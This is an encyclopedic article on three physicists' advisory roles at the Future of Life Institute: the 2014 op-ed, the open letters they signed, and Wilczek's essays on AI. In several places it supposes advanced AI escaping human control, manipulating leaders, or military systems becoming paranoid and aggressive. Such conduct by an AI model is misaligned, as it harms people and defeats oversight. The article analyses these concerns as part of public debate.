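# Frank Wilczek, Alan Guth and Saul Perlmutter as advisers to the Future of Life Institute

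## Who the three physicists are and what their advisory role involved

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a researcher in developmental psychology at Boston University. It started as a group of volunteers who met around Boston to think up projects, and now has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It funds AI safety research, lobbies governments, runs conferences and publishes open letters.

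Frank Wilczek, Alan Guth and Saul Perlmutter were members of the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, which was made up of scientists and public figures. A separate board of directors governs the institute. All three physicists became known for their work in particle physics or cosmology, not computing.

Much of FLI's work concerns AI. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The singularity is a hypothesised runaway process in which machines repeatedly improve their own design and far surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that no current model of reality could predict what would follow. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding each attack. It does not require anything close to superintelligence,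 and FLI treated it as a near-term problem from the start.

### Three careers in physics

Wilczek, a professor at MIT, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. He was a 21-year-old graduate student at Princeton when he and David Gross worked out the properties of gluons, the particles that carry the force. The force grows weaker as quarks come closer together, a property called asymptotic freedom. The Future of Life Institute's *Frank Wilczek*, a short web profile, also describes him as the inventor of axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter.

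Guth, also a professor at MIT, developed the theory of cosmic inflation. According to the theory, a subatomic speck doubled in size repeatedly in a tiny fraction of a second, which would explain what set off the Big Bang. The Future of Life Institute's *Alan Guth* describes inflation as "the most broadly accepted theory of our cosmic origins". Guth won the Gruber Prize in Cosmology in 2004, the Fundamental Physics Prize in 2012 and the Kavli Prize in 2014, but he has not won a Nobel Prize.

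Perlmutter is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and an astrophysicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. He led one of the two teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and he shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics with two members of the rival team. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Saul Perlmutter*, he also has a strong interest in science education and outreach.

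### How Tegmark assembled the board

Krakovna credited Tegmark with the board. Writing shortly after FLI's launch event in May 2014, she called it impressive and singled out the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Aguirre told the launch audience that busy scientists had agreed to advise the new institute. Tegmark was fairly new to AI safety. While on tour for his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, he had visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and asked how he could help. One of his hosts later recalled asking for much less than a new institute with a board of famous advisers.

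By 2017 the board had 14 members, thirteen men and one woman, according to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Not all members of this "scientific" board were scientists. They included the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, had joined in January 2015, as the Future of Life Institute announced in its *January 2015 newsletter* (2015).

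Some of these people were already involved with organisations concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. Moss (2014) listed Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The list appeared in a notice on the philosophy faculty's website about an op-ed on AI that the three had written with Wilczek. Church also advised CSER, and Tallinn had co-founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, another FLI adviser.

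Wilczek was Tegmark's colleague in physics at MIT and had worked with both of FLI's physicist founders, Tegmark and Aguirre, years before the institute existed. In 2006 the three of them and Rees, who also became an FLI adviser, published *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* in the journal *Physical Review D*. Guth was also a colleague of Tegmark's at MIT, and a cosmologist like him. These ties are circumstantial, but they make it likely that Wilczek and Guth were each invited personally.

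No such tie is on record for Perlmutter, and how he came to join the board is unknown. Tegmark took his doctorate at Berkeley, Perlmutter's university, in 1994, with a thesis on the early universe, and Russell teaches there, but this does not establish that either of them knew Perlmutter.

### What advisers did

The best general evidence of what the advisers did is a remark by Krakovna, one of FLI's founders. She wrote that the board was "not just for prestige", and that the local members came to FLI's meetings while some of the others took part in projects remotely. As a founder she was in a position to know, but she was introducing FLI to potential supporters soon after its launch, and she did not say which advisers came or how often. "Local members" could mean Wilczek and Guth, who both worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but it could equally mean Church at Harvard or Erik Brynjolfsson,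 an MIT economist who was also on the board. Perlmutter was on the other side of the country, so he could at most have taken part remotely.

The evidence of involvement is firmer for Wilczek, the only one of the three whose own words connect him with FLI's internal work. FLI held its launch at MIT on 24 May 2014 as a panel discussion chaired by Alda. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed Wilczek's subject as near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn's as long-term AI and the singularity. Wilczek told the audience that malignant AI had been a main focus of discussions within FLI. This suggests that he had sat in on some of those discussions, or at least followed them closely enough to describe them in public.

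Wilczek appeared for FLI again two years later, at a conference on reducing the danger of nuclear war that the institute helped to run at MIT on 2 April 2016. More than 200 people attended. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists him among the speakers and panelists, along with the former defence secretary William Perry. This is good evidence that he stayed involved after the launch, though the conference was about nuclear weapons, not AI.

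No comparable account of Guth or Perlmutter taking part in a meeting, panel or project has come to light. FLI did publicize other advisers' activities. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credited Brynjolfsson with leading an open letter on AI and the economy, which more than 1,000 people signed, and reported that Hawking had explained the goals of the wider movement for beneficial AI at a Google conference. An early FLI newsletter praised a talk that Rees gave at Harvard on existential risk. Russell helped to launch the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. The 2015 report does not mention Wilczek, Guth or Perlmutter.

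None of the three physicists attended the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that shaped FLI's early work on AI. The conference produced a document on research priorities, which became the basis of FLI's first grant programme, and Musk announced a $10 million donation to help pay for the grants. FLI's guest list, *The Future of AI*, includes Musk, Russell, Rossi and Brynjolfsson. It does not include the three physicists, Hawking, Rees or Church, so absence was common among advisers whose field was not AI or its economic effects.

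However, an omission from these documents is weak evidence that something didn't happen, because FLI wrote its annual reports partly to thank donors and advertise results. If Guth had given Tegmark an opinion by telephone, for example, it would not have appeared in them. In both 2015 and 2016, FLI attributed its leadership and administration mainly to unpaid directors and volunteers, a group that did not include the advisers.

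### When FLI listed them

Wilczek was on the advisory board by May 2014, the earliest date for any of the three. A few days before the launch, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, announced the event and called him a board member, along with Church, Alda and Tallinn. "Board member" was imprecise, since Tallinn was a founder and the others were advisers.

Perlmutter first appears later in the securely dated documents. The 2018 copy of the Wikipedia article lists him and Wilczek as members as of 2017. Its editors cited, among other things, FLI's own "Who we are" page, which they had read in June 2014. Perlmutter may therefore have been on the list from the first weeks, but a page read in 2014 cannot prove who was a member in 2017, and the editors may have taken his name from another source.

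The board was still active enough to replace a member at the end of 2019. Hawking, whom Tegmark called a "founding advisory board member" in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), had died in March 2018. Kumar (2020) announced in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* that the astronomer Sandra Faber would take his place. In March 2022, Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* still listed 14 board members, including Perlmutter, Wilczek and Faber.

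Neither version of the article names Guth, but both lists are partial. The 2018 copy names eight of the 14 members, and FLI's own publications add Brynjolfsson, Rees and Rossi, so Guth could have held one of the other three seats. The only page that gives him a title is The Org's *Alan Guth*, an entry in an online directory of organisations, which lists him as "Scientific Advisor". Directories of this kind are poor sources, but the entry's biography of Guth matches FLI's profile of him word for word. Whoever compiled it was probably copying from FLI's website, and the title may well come from there too. His membership is therefore credible, but the entry is undated and doesn't show when he served.

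It is equally unclear when the advisory roles ended. By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page listed five directors, who were the institute's five founders, and several dozen staff, but no scientific advisory board. The page included thanks to past volunteers but no mention of past advisers, and the November 2026 copy was the same in both respects. Wilczek's and Perlmutter's listings therefore ended between March 2022 and September 2026. FLI may have dissolved the board, let it lapse or stopped publishing it.

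Profiles of all three physicists were still online in late 2025. Each gives the man's university post and summarizes his physics, but none mentions an advisory role or gives dates. The site also contains old text. The Future of Life Institute's *Sandra Faber* still described Rees as an "FLI Advisory Board Member" in October 2025, which might mean that the board existed then or only that nobody had edited the page.

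Knowing exactly when each physicist was an adviser would tell us little about his influence, because FLI gave the same title to Musk, whose money paid for much of the early grant programme, and to Morgan Freeman. FLI displayed the physicists' names for years, so they probably consented and sympathised with its general aim of keeping technology from doing catastrophic harm. Whether they agreed with particular policies is much less certain, because those policies changed. In 2015 FLI's work on AI was mainly funding safety research. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. A physicist who agreed in 2014 to advise FLI was not endorsing this later position. A signature is better evidence of agreement, since it shows that a person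 supported a particular text on a particular date.

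## What they signed: the 2014 op-ed and later public letters

In April 2014, a month before FLI's launch event, Wilczek, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark published an op-ed in the Huffington Post warning about AI. The Independent published a lightly edited version on 1 May, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

### The argument of the op-ed

The occasion for the op-ed was *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas. Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind ends up on the internet, with disastrous results. The authors worried that the film would tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, which they thought could be "our worst mistake in history". They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri, and predicted that advances in the coming decades would make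 these look minor.

The 2014 op-ed begins with the benefits of AI, arguing that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. The signatories did not oppose AI. Their hopes and fears both rested on the idea that intelligence is very powerful.

They sorted the risks by how soon each might arrive. In the near term, armed forces were considering autonomous weapons, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great upheaval to the economy, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had argued in *The Second Machine Age*. Further ahead, machines might surpass people altogether.

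The long-term argument starts from physics. A brain is an arrangement of particles that computes, and it is hard to dispute that no physical law prevents other arrangements from performing "even more advanced computations". The authors overstated the point slightly when they wrote that there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved, because physics does limit computing. For example, no signal can travel faster than light. But nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of that speed, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

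However, the premise establishes only that smarter machines are physically possible, as a city on Mars is. It doesn't establish how to build such a machine, how long that would take, whether anyone will succeed or what the machine's motives would be.

The authors partly filled this gap with an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result is the singularity if each round of improvement is easy enough, but progress could level off if each round is much harder than the last. The authors did not discuss this second case, and claimed only that an explosive transition "is possible".

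The op-ed also gave no reason why a machine would use its abilities against anyone. It described how AI might outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. Its main concern was control. In the short term, it said, the impact of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". A treaty on autonomous weapons can work because governments can sign it and be blamed for breaking it. A treaty would not help against a machine that its own makers could not control, and preventing that requires technical work in advance.

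To show how little of this work was under way, the authors compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here", they wrote, but was doing more or less that about AI. The comparison is fair in that a distant arrival is no excuse for failing to prepare, but it also assumes some of what the authors needed to prove. The aliens have said roughly when they will arrive, whereas nobody knew when or whether superhuman AI would come. People also build AI, so they have some influence over what it will be like.

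The op-ed ended with the complaint that little serious research on these issues was being done outside four non-profits (FLI itself, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) and with the question of what people could do now to improve the odds. It did not propose a ban or a pause. The Huffington Post version, which the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* excerpted on 22 April, called these institutes "small" and addressed its final appeal to everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The Independent's version dropped both phrases.

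Including FLI was generous, since it had not yet held its launch, but also self-interested, since Tegmark had co-founded it and the other three authors were its advisers by May, if not before. All but Wilczek also advised the Cambridge centre. The author notes in The Independent listed university posts, prizes and books but did not mention either organisation. The notes that Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) supplied to the Huffington Post also omitted FLI. The complaint may still have been accurate, but the authors should have disclosed that they were recommending their own organisations.

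### Authorship and reception

No first-hand account of who drafted the op-ed has come to light, and Wilczek's contribution is unknown. Each outlet credited the author it was most interested in. The Independent named only Hawking in its headline, MIT News described the article as co-authored by Tegmark, and the Goodreads description of Russell's book *Human Compatible* attributes a line from the op-ed to Russell.

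The Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), repeats the op-ed's sentence about the huge potential benefits almost word for word, but omits war from the list of things AI might eradicate. Tegmark was the contact for that letter and Russell was the first signatory listed, so one of them may have drafted both texts, or the institute may have reused the sentence. The op-ed's passage about particles sounds like a physicist wrote it, but three of the four authors were physicists. Wilczek's name on the op-ed is good evidence that he agreed with it, but no evidence that he wrote any particular part.

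Some of the coverage was favorable. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our ‘Worst Mistake In History’* welcomed Hawking's help, as "such a high profile scientist", in getting the word out, and mentioned the other three authors afterwards. CSER called the risks "very plausible", though three of the authors were its own advisers. Famous names continued to draw attention to the message. Scientific American's later column *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* asked why Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk were all alarmed, and answered that they were responding to an initiative by Tegmark.

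Some readers also gave the physicists' names little weight because AI was well outside their field, and some complained that the article relied more on its authors' fame than on argument. The usual reply was that Russell, whose field was AI, had signed it too.

The objection applies to only some of the op-ed's claims. Physicists are good judges of whether a physical law rules out machines that compute better than brains. They have no special knowledge of when such machines will arrive or what they will do, so Wilczek's Nobel Prize should count for very little on those questions. Russell's opinion should count for more, though it is only one expert's view. Other leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, signed the 2015 research letter. But that letter only recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention a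 singularity or a loss of control. Their signatures therefore show support for the op-ed's call for research, but not necessarily for its forecast.

The request also doesn't depend much on anyone's authority. If a disaster is possible and hardly anyone is studying it, some research is worth funding even if the disaster is unlikely. Expertise matters much more when the demand is as burdensome as a prohibition, which Wilczek supported eleven years later.

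### Who signed what

FLI invites the public to sign many of its letters, which can attract tens of thousands of signatures, and the published lists often include only some of them. A missing name therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person refused to sign, or even that they didn't sign. The table shows what is known about the three physicists. No signature by Guth has been found on any of these texts.

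| Text | Date | Wilczek | Perlmutter | Guth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter on AI research priorities | January 2015 | Not on selected list | Not on selected list | Not on selected list |
| FLI letter against autonomous weapons | July 2015 | Signed | Not on selected lists | Not on selected lists |
| FLI letter for a nuclear weapons ban | Early 2017 | Signed | Not among the 30 laureates listed | Not on selected list |
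| FLI letter for a pause in AI training | March 2023 | Not on early partial list | Not on early partial list | Not on early partial list |
| Mainau Declaration on nuclear weapons (not FLI) | July 2024 | Not on list of September 2024 | Signed | Not a Nobel laureate |
| Statement on Superintelligence (FLI) | October 2025 | Signed | Not among the first five laureates | No signature found |

*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the research letter on 11 January 2015. FLI's page lists more than 80 "prominent signatories", including at least seven FLI advisers, among them Hawking, Rees and Church. Wilczek's absence from the list is a little surprising, since the letter borrowed from an op-ed he had signed. But Tegmark is also missing, and he was certainly not against the letter.

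The letter against autonomous weapons came out on 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI organised the letter, and the idea was Russell's, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that such weapons were feasible within years, not decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no costly or rare materials, so once one major power developed them, others would follow, mass production would make them cheap, and they would reach terrorists and dictators. The letter acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owned them, but argued that it would also make going to war easier. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not have covered cruise missiles or drones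 whose targets a human pilot chooses, and the letter accepted that AI could make battlefields safer in other ways.

io9's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* named Wilczek when the letter had little more than a thousand signatures, so he signed at or very near the start. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) listed him among 12,904 "other endorsers", separate from the 2,274 researchers in AI and robotics. FLI thus made clear which signatories had expertise in the field, whereas the op-ed had left that to the notes about its authors. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated the same letter with a shorter list of notable signatories that left Wilczek out.

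FLI's 2017 letter supported United Nations negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. *Hawking, Higgs and Over 3,000 Other Scientists Support UN Nuclear Ban Negotiations* (Conn, 2017) reported that the diplomat chairing the talks received the letter on 27 March. The signatories wrote that scientists "bear a special responsibility" for nuclear weapons because scientists invented them. Physicists can say this with more authority than they have on AI. Wilczek signed, as did David Gross and David Politzer, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize with him.

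Perlmutter had probably not signed this letter by the month before the talks, when Scientific American published Tegmark's *Why 3,000 Scientists Think Nuclear Arsenals Make Us Less Safe*. Tegmark wrote that 30 Nobel laureates had signed. The list below his article is only a selection of the 3,000 names, but it contains exactly 30 laureates, so it is probably complete for them, and Perlmutter is not on it. The list doesn't show whether Guth had signed, because he has no Nobel Prize and could be among the names it omits.

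Perlmutter showed concern about nuclear war in the one public statement he is known to have signed, the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons*. It warned of "a significant probability" that someone would use nuclear weapons by accident or on purpose, and called on all nations to ensure that this never happens. He and 29 other laureates signed it on 5 July 2024, at the end of a meeting in Germany. Every laureate present endorsed it, so he may not have been acting on his own initiative. By late September 104 laureates had signed, but Wilczek had not. He had supported an outright ban on the weapons seven years earlier, so he is unlikely to have objected to the declaration's aim. He may never have received it.

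The Mainau Declaration does not mention AI, so Perlmutter's signature does not indicate his views on it. Nobel laureates later connected AI and nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) called for nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over nuclear command, and CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reported a similar appeal from a meeting in Italy. It is not established whether Wilczek or Perlmutter signed either declaration.

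FLI's demands on AI itself had meanwhile become stronger. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures. *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) reproduces several hundred of the earliest, which include Russell, Musk and several physicists but none of the three advisers. That is too small a share of the total to show whether any of the three signed later.

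Wilczek did sign the next and strongest of these texts, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the op-ed had not done. The prohibition would stay in force until there was both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably", so scientific consensus alone would not end it. The Statement sets no end date and does not specify who would judge the consensus, how much public support would be enough or who would enforce the prohibition. Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

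The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Wilczek as a signatory. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) website now dates the release 27 March 2026. That date is misleading, because Fortune covered the launch on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025), and FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the same October date.

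According to the release, five Nobel laureates were among the initial signatories: Wilczek, Hinton, the astrophysicist John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn. Perlmutter was therefore not an initial signatory. FLI counted eight laureates by the end of the month, so he could have signed later, but there is no evidence that he did.

Between 2014 and 2025, Wilczek went from asking for more research to supporting a prohibition. It is less clear whether he had become more pessimistic. The op-ed had already raised the possibility that nobody could control advanced AI, and the same fear can justify stronger measures as the technology gets closer. FLI's release quotes many signatories on their reasons for signing, but not Wilczek.

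## What Wilczek has said about AI in his own talks and essays

Wilczek's own talks and essays reveal more about his thinking than the texts he signed with others. His most persistent worry has been military AI. He has been less worried about machines overtaking people in general, which in 2019 he expected to take decades at least.

### Why military AI worried him

At FLI's launch in May 2014 (Tegmark published a video and transcript), Wilczek argued that military AI is dangerous because armies want machines designed to anticipate attacks and respond to them, so the designers are in effect building in paranoia. He also pointed out that a change of software could turn a delivery drone into a weapon. If so, a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can't tell from the outside what software a drone will run later.

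As remedies, Wilczek suggested international standards, civilian review of military projects, weaknesses deliberately built into the machines, and a repository of technical knowledge. Some of these depend on others. No army wants a weapon with a known weakness unless its rivals' weapons have one too, which would require an international standard and a way to check that everyone follows it.

He justified acting early as a kind of insurance. Like the op-ed's call for research, this argument does not require a disaster to be likely. The analogy is imperfect, because insurance pays out after a loss, whereas a safeguard is useful only if it prevents one. It also works best for measures that require little sacrifice. A repository of knowledge costs little, but a country that weakens its own weapons might give up a great deal of security.

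Wilczek made similar proposals to a study group at Arizona State University's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law, probably in the mid-2010s. The group also planned to discuss Thomas Piketty's predictions about inequality, which became famous in 2014. According to the college's *We are They. They are Us*, Wilczek worried that private AI armies might one day take over the world, and he thought openness, meaning no secret research, was the most promising remedy. He said openness had worked fairly well in computer security and that, because "most people are good", they would keep the few bad actors in check.

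The comparison with computer security is weaker than it looks. When someone reveals a flaw in a program, its maker can usually fix it for everyone. Publishing the design of an autonomous weapon helps anyone who wants to build one, and that can't be undone. Disclosing which projects exist and what they are for would avoid this problem and might calm rivals, but armed forces are especially reluctant to share such information.

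Members of the study group also raised the possibility that AI might develop purposes of its own. Wilczek thought this was still fairly far off. He saw a more pressing danger in systems that gradually remove people from decisions, and he called human control a safety net against "unknown unknowns".

His clearest account of why military AI might go wrong is *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (Wilczek, 2015), a short essay for Edge, a website that publishes scientists and other thinkers. The essay starts from David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning roughly that reasoning serves motives it did not create. Wilczek applied this to machines: "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." A very intelligent machine is therefore not necessarily wise or kind, and its behavior depends on the incentives its makers trained or built into it.

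A military machine should be alert to threats and good at fighting them, but Wilczek argued that if these qualities go "even slightly awry" they turn into paranoia and aggression. He warned that researchers might find they had helped to create armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He accepted that the incentives of powerful AI could go wrong in many other ways, but found this one the most plausible because militaries have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel they must compete with one another.

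Wilczek's argument explains why an AI might be hostile, which the 2014 op-ed did not. It doesn't depend on a singularity or an unexplained change in the machine's goals, because the hostility is an exaggerated version of the behavior the customer requested. The Cold War also suggests that false alarms are a danger. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong. A machine built to be suspicious might have reacted differently if no person could overrule it.

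Wilczek's argument applies much better to some military systems than to others. A missile that steers towards a ship has no general attitude to threats, so it can't become paranoid in any useful sense. The danger he described requires a system that interprets an enemy's intentions and has the authority to act on its conclusions. He claimed this was the most plausible route to disaster, but he didn't estimate how likely it was or examine the alternatives in detail.

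Wilczek turned the same idea into fiction in *Reality Bytes*, a short story that first appeared in Time and that FLI republished with a note that he sat on its advisory board. In the story, people fear that a superintelligence will turn on humanity, but they are mistaken because humans have nothing it wants. Instead, the AIs fight each other in wars that grow out of ordinary human rivalries. The first war begins when two retailers' delivery drones get in each other's way, and their owners can't remove the goal of market dominance they had given the drones. The second is between the great powers' robot armies, which combine superhuman thinking with "aggressive paranoia", and it starts over a suspicion that someone is manipulating the weather.

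The story is partly a joke. Its history of the wars turns out to be a trailer for a video game from the year 2115, and the time traveller who brought it back has come to warn people about virtual reality. The story adds commercial competition to military competition as a source of bad incentives, though it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Governments have moved slowly on the standards Wilczek wanted. In November 2026, a UN arms conference agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether they would be binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*).

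### Minds made of matter

Wilczek's other long-standing theme is that there is no deep difference between human and machine intelligence. In his 2015 essay he discussed the idea that the mind emerges from matter, which the biologist Francis Crick called the "Astonishing Hypothesis". If that is true, Wilczek wrote, "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and the natural and artificial kinds differ only in how they are made. He conceded that this was still a large difference, because brains use many noisy units firing at once, while most computers use much faster digital units that work in sequence. But he thought the distinction was fading as engineers built neural networks in silicon and people came to rely on digital devices. He already felt that his laptop was an extension of himself.

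He developed the argument in *The Unity of Intelligence*, his chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI that Brockman edited. Wilczek asked whether an artificial intelligence could be conscious, creative or evil, and said it would be very surprising if the answers were not "Yes, Yes, and Yes". He reasoned that the human mind emerges from matter, and that matter is what physicists say it is, so the mind emerges from physical processes that people understand and can reproduce artificially. He concluded that natural intelligence is a special case of artificial intelligence.

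The premise that the mind depends on matter has strong support. As Wilczek noted, nobody has found a mental power that works apart from physical events in a living body. The step to artificial minds is also sound if it means that an exact physical copy of a brain would do whatever the original does. The argument is harder to extend to the computers people build, because they are not copies of brains. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulating a rainstorm does not get anyone wet, and that simulating a mind might likewise fail to produce one. Knowing the laws that govern atoms does not settle whether consciousness depends on what a brain computes or on what it is made of.

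Creativity and evil are easier cases, because people usually judge them by results. Whether or not it feels anything, a machine that produces original and valuable work is creative in the sense that matters to most people, and a machine that sets out to harm people is dangerous. Wilczek did not regard consciousness as a central problem. When the novelist Ian McEwan asked him in 2019 about the chances of a self-conscious machine, he replied that most physicists consider consciousness an epiphenomenon, a by-product that has no effects of its own.

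At the FLI launch, Wilczek said that the law would have to recognise machine persons. There is a precedent for this, since the law already treats companies as persons so that they can own property and be sued. But companies have this status for practical convenience, and nobody wrongs a company by dissolving it. If Wilczek is right that a machine can be conscious, it might have a much stronger claim to legal status than a company does.

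His view of minds also affected how he thought people should talk about AI. The 2014 op-ed had compared its arrival to that of an alien civilisation. Less than a year later, in the Edge essay, Wilczek wrote that AI "is not the product of an alien invasion" but an artefact of a particular human culture, whose values it reflects. In 2019 he went further and objected to any talk of "us versus them". AI's human origin doesn't make it safe, since some human cultures produce paranoid armies, but it does put responsibility on the people who build it. The chapter in *Possible Minds* ends with an image from Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John*, whose superhuman hero fondly calls ordinary people "the Archaeopteryx of the spirit". Archaeopteryx was an early relative of birds, and Wilczek called it a noble creature and "a bridge to greater ones". He could evidently imagine greater minds succeeding ours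 without seeing that as a catastrophe.

### The 2019 forecast

At an Edge meeting, Wilczek gave his fullest account of how AI might develop, *Ecology of Intelligence* (Wilczek, 2019). He began with the advantages of machines. They correct errors well, can copy large amounts of information exactly, don't need food, and don't die. Because they are modular, an engineer can give one a new sense by plugging in an ultraviolet camera. He said it was almost paradoxical that machines with so many advantages weren't doing better.

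He particularly emphasized speed, but he overstated the difference. He said that transistors perform 10 billion operations per second, while people can distinguish only about 40 images per second before a film looks continuous. He called this a factor of at least a billion, "plus an order of magnitude", but 10 billion divided by 40 is 250 million. The comparison is also uneven, because a transistor is a single component and seeing a film takes a large part of the brain. A fairer comparison is with a single neuron, which can fire up to a few hundred times per second. The transistor is tens of millions of times faster than that, but this doesn't make a computer that much faster at thinking, because billions of neurons work at the same time.

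Wilczek then turned to the brain's advantages and sorted them by whether engineers could soon match them. Brains are compact because they use all three dimensions, whereas chips are nearly flat. They repair themselves, and they come with excellent eyes, ears and muscles. He thought ordinary engineering could make progress on all of these. Human senses are still far from the best that physics allows. The eye samples a narrow band of light, reduces it to three crude averages and ignores polarisation.

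Wilczek argued that the brain's real advantage is in how its parts grow and connect. It contains tens of billions of neurons or more, each a sophisticated device. They come from cells that multiply exponentially, whereas no factory makes complex machines that reproduce themselves. Each neuron also has thousands of connections, while a unit on a chip has perhaps a hundred. A child's brain starts with far more connections than it needs and learns by strengthening some and discarding others as it interacts with the world. Artificial neural networks learn in a similar way, but Wilczek thought that biological ones were "on another scale altogether".

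From this Wilczek concluded that no singularity was imminent because "the engineering substrate just isn't there", and that quantum computing would not supply it. The crossover would "fortunately" take "decades, if not centuries". He did not doubt that it would come, and when Seth Lloyd, a quantum engineer at MIT, asked whether his main point was that this would happen but slowly, he said yes. He expected consumers to want cleverer helpers, armies an edge, and space agencies explorers that could survive radiation without carrying water.

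Wilczek's optimism depended on the slow pace. He expected a long period in which unaided people, people enhanced by technology, independent machines and networks would coexist, which he called an ecology of intelligence. A few decades is very short for biological evolution, but it would give political and economic institutions time to adapt, and people and machines time to work out how to treat each other. He thought it "very misguided" to suppose that anyone could program morality, and compared it to walking or learning a language, which nobody can write instructions for. People learn these things by doing them, and he expected machines to learn morality the same way.

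This hope conflicts somewhat with his insurance argument. Learning from experience works when mistakes are small enough to survive. In a discussion of self-driving cars, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the claim that they were already safer than human drivers, and Wilczek took the exchange as a lesson in the danger of solving complicated problems without practical experience. That is reasonable for cars, because engineers can study a crash and improve the next model, but society might not survive finding out that an army of machines is paranoid. Wilczek acknowledged in the same talk that military AI could "easily go awry", but he did not explain how society would learn from that kind of mistake in time.

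### How the forecast has held up

Wilczek was right that a singularity was not imminent in 2019, but his longer-term forecast looks much weaker now. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models by November 2026. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

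These are largely software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time is not yet reliable enough to do an employee's job. The tasks also provide little evidence about skills such as walking or repairing a boiler. So METR's result does not show that machines have overtaken people in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they might need centuries to do so.

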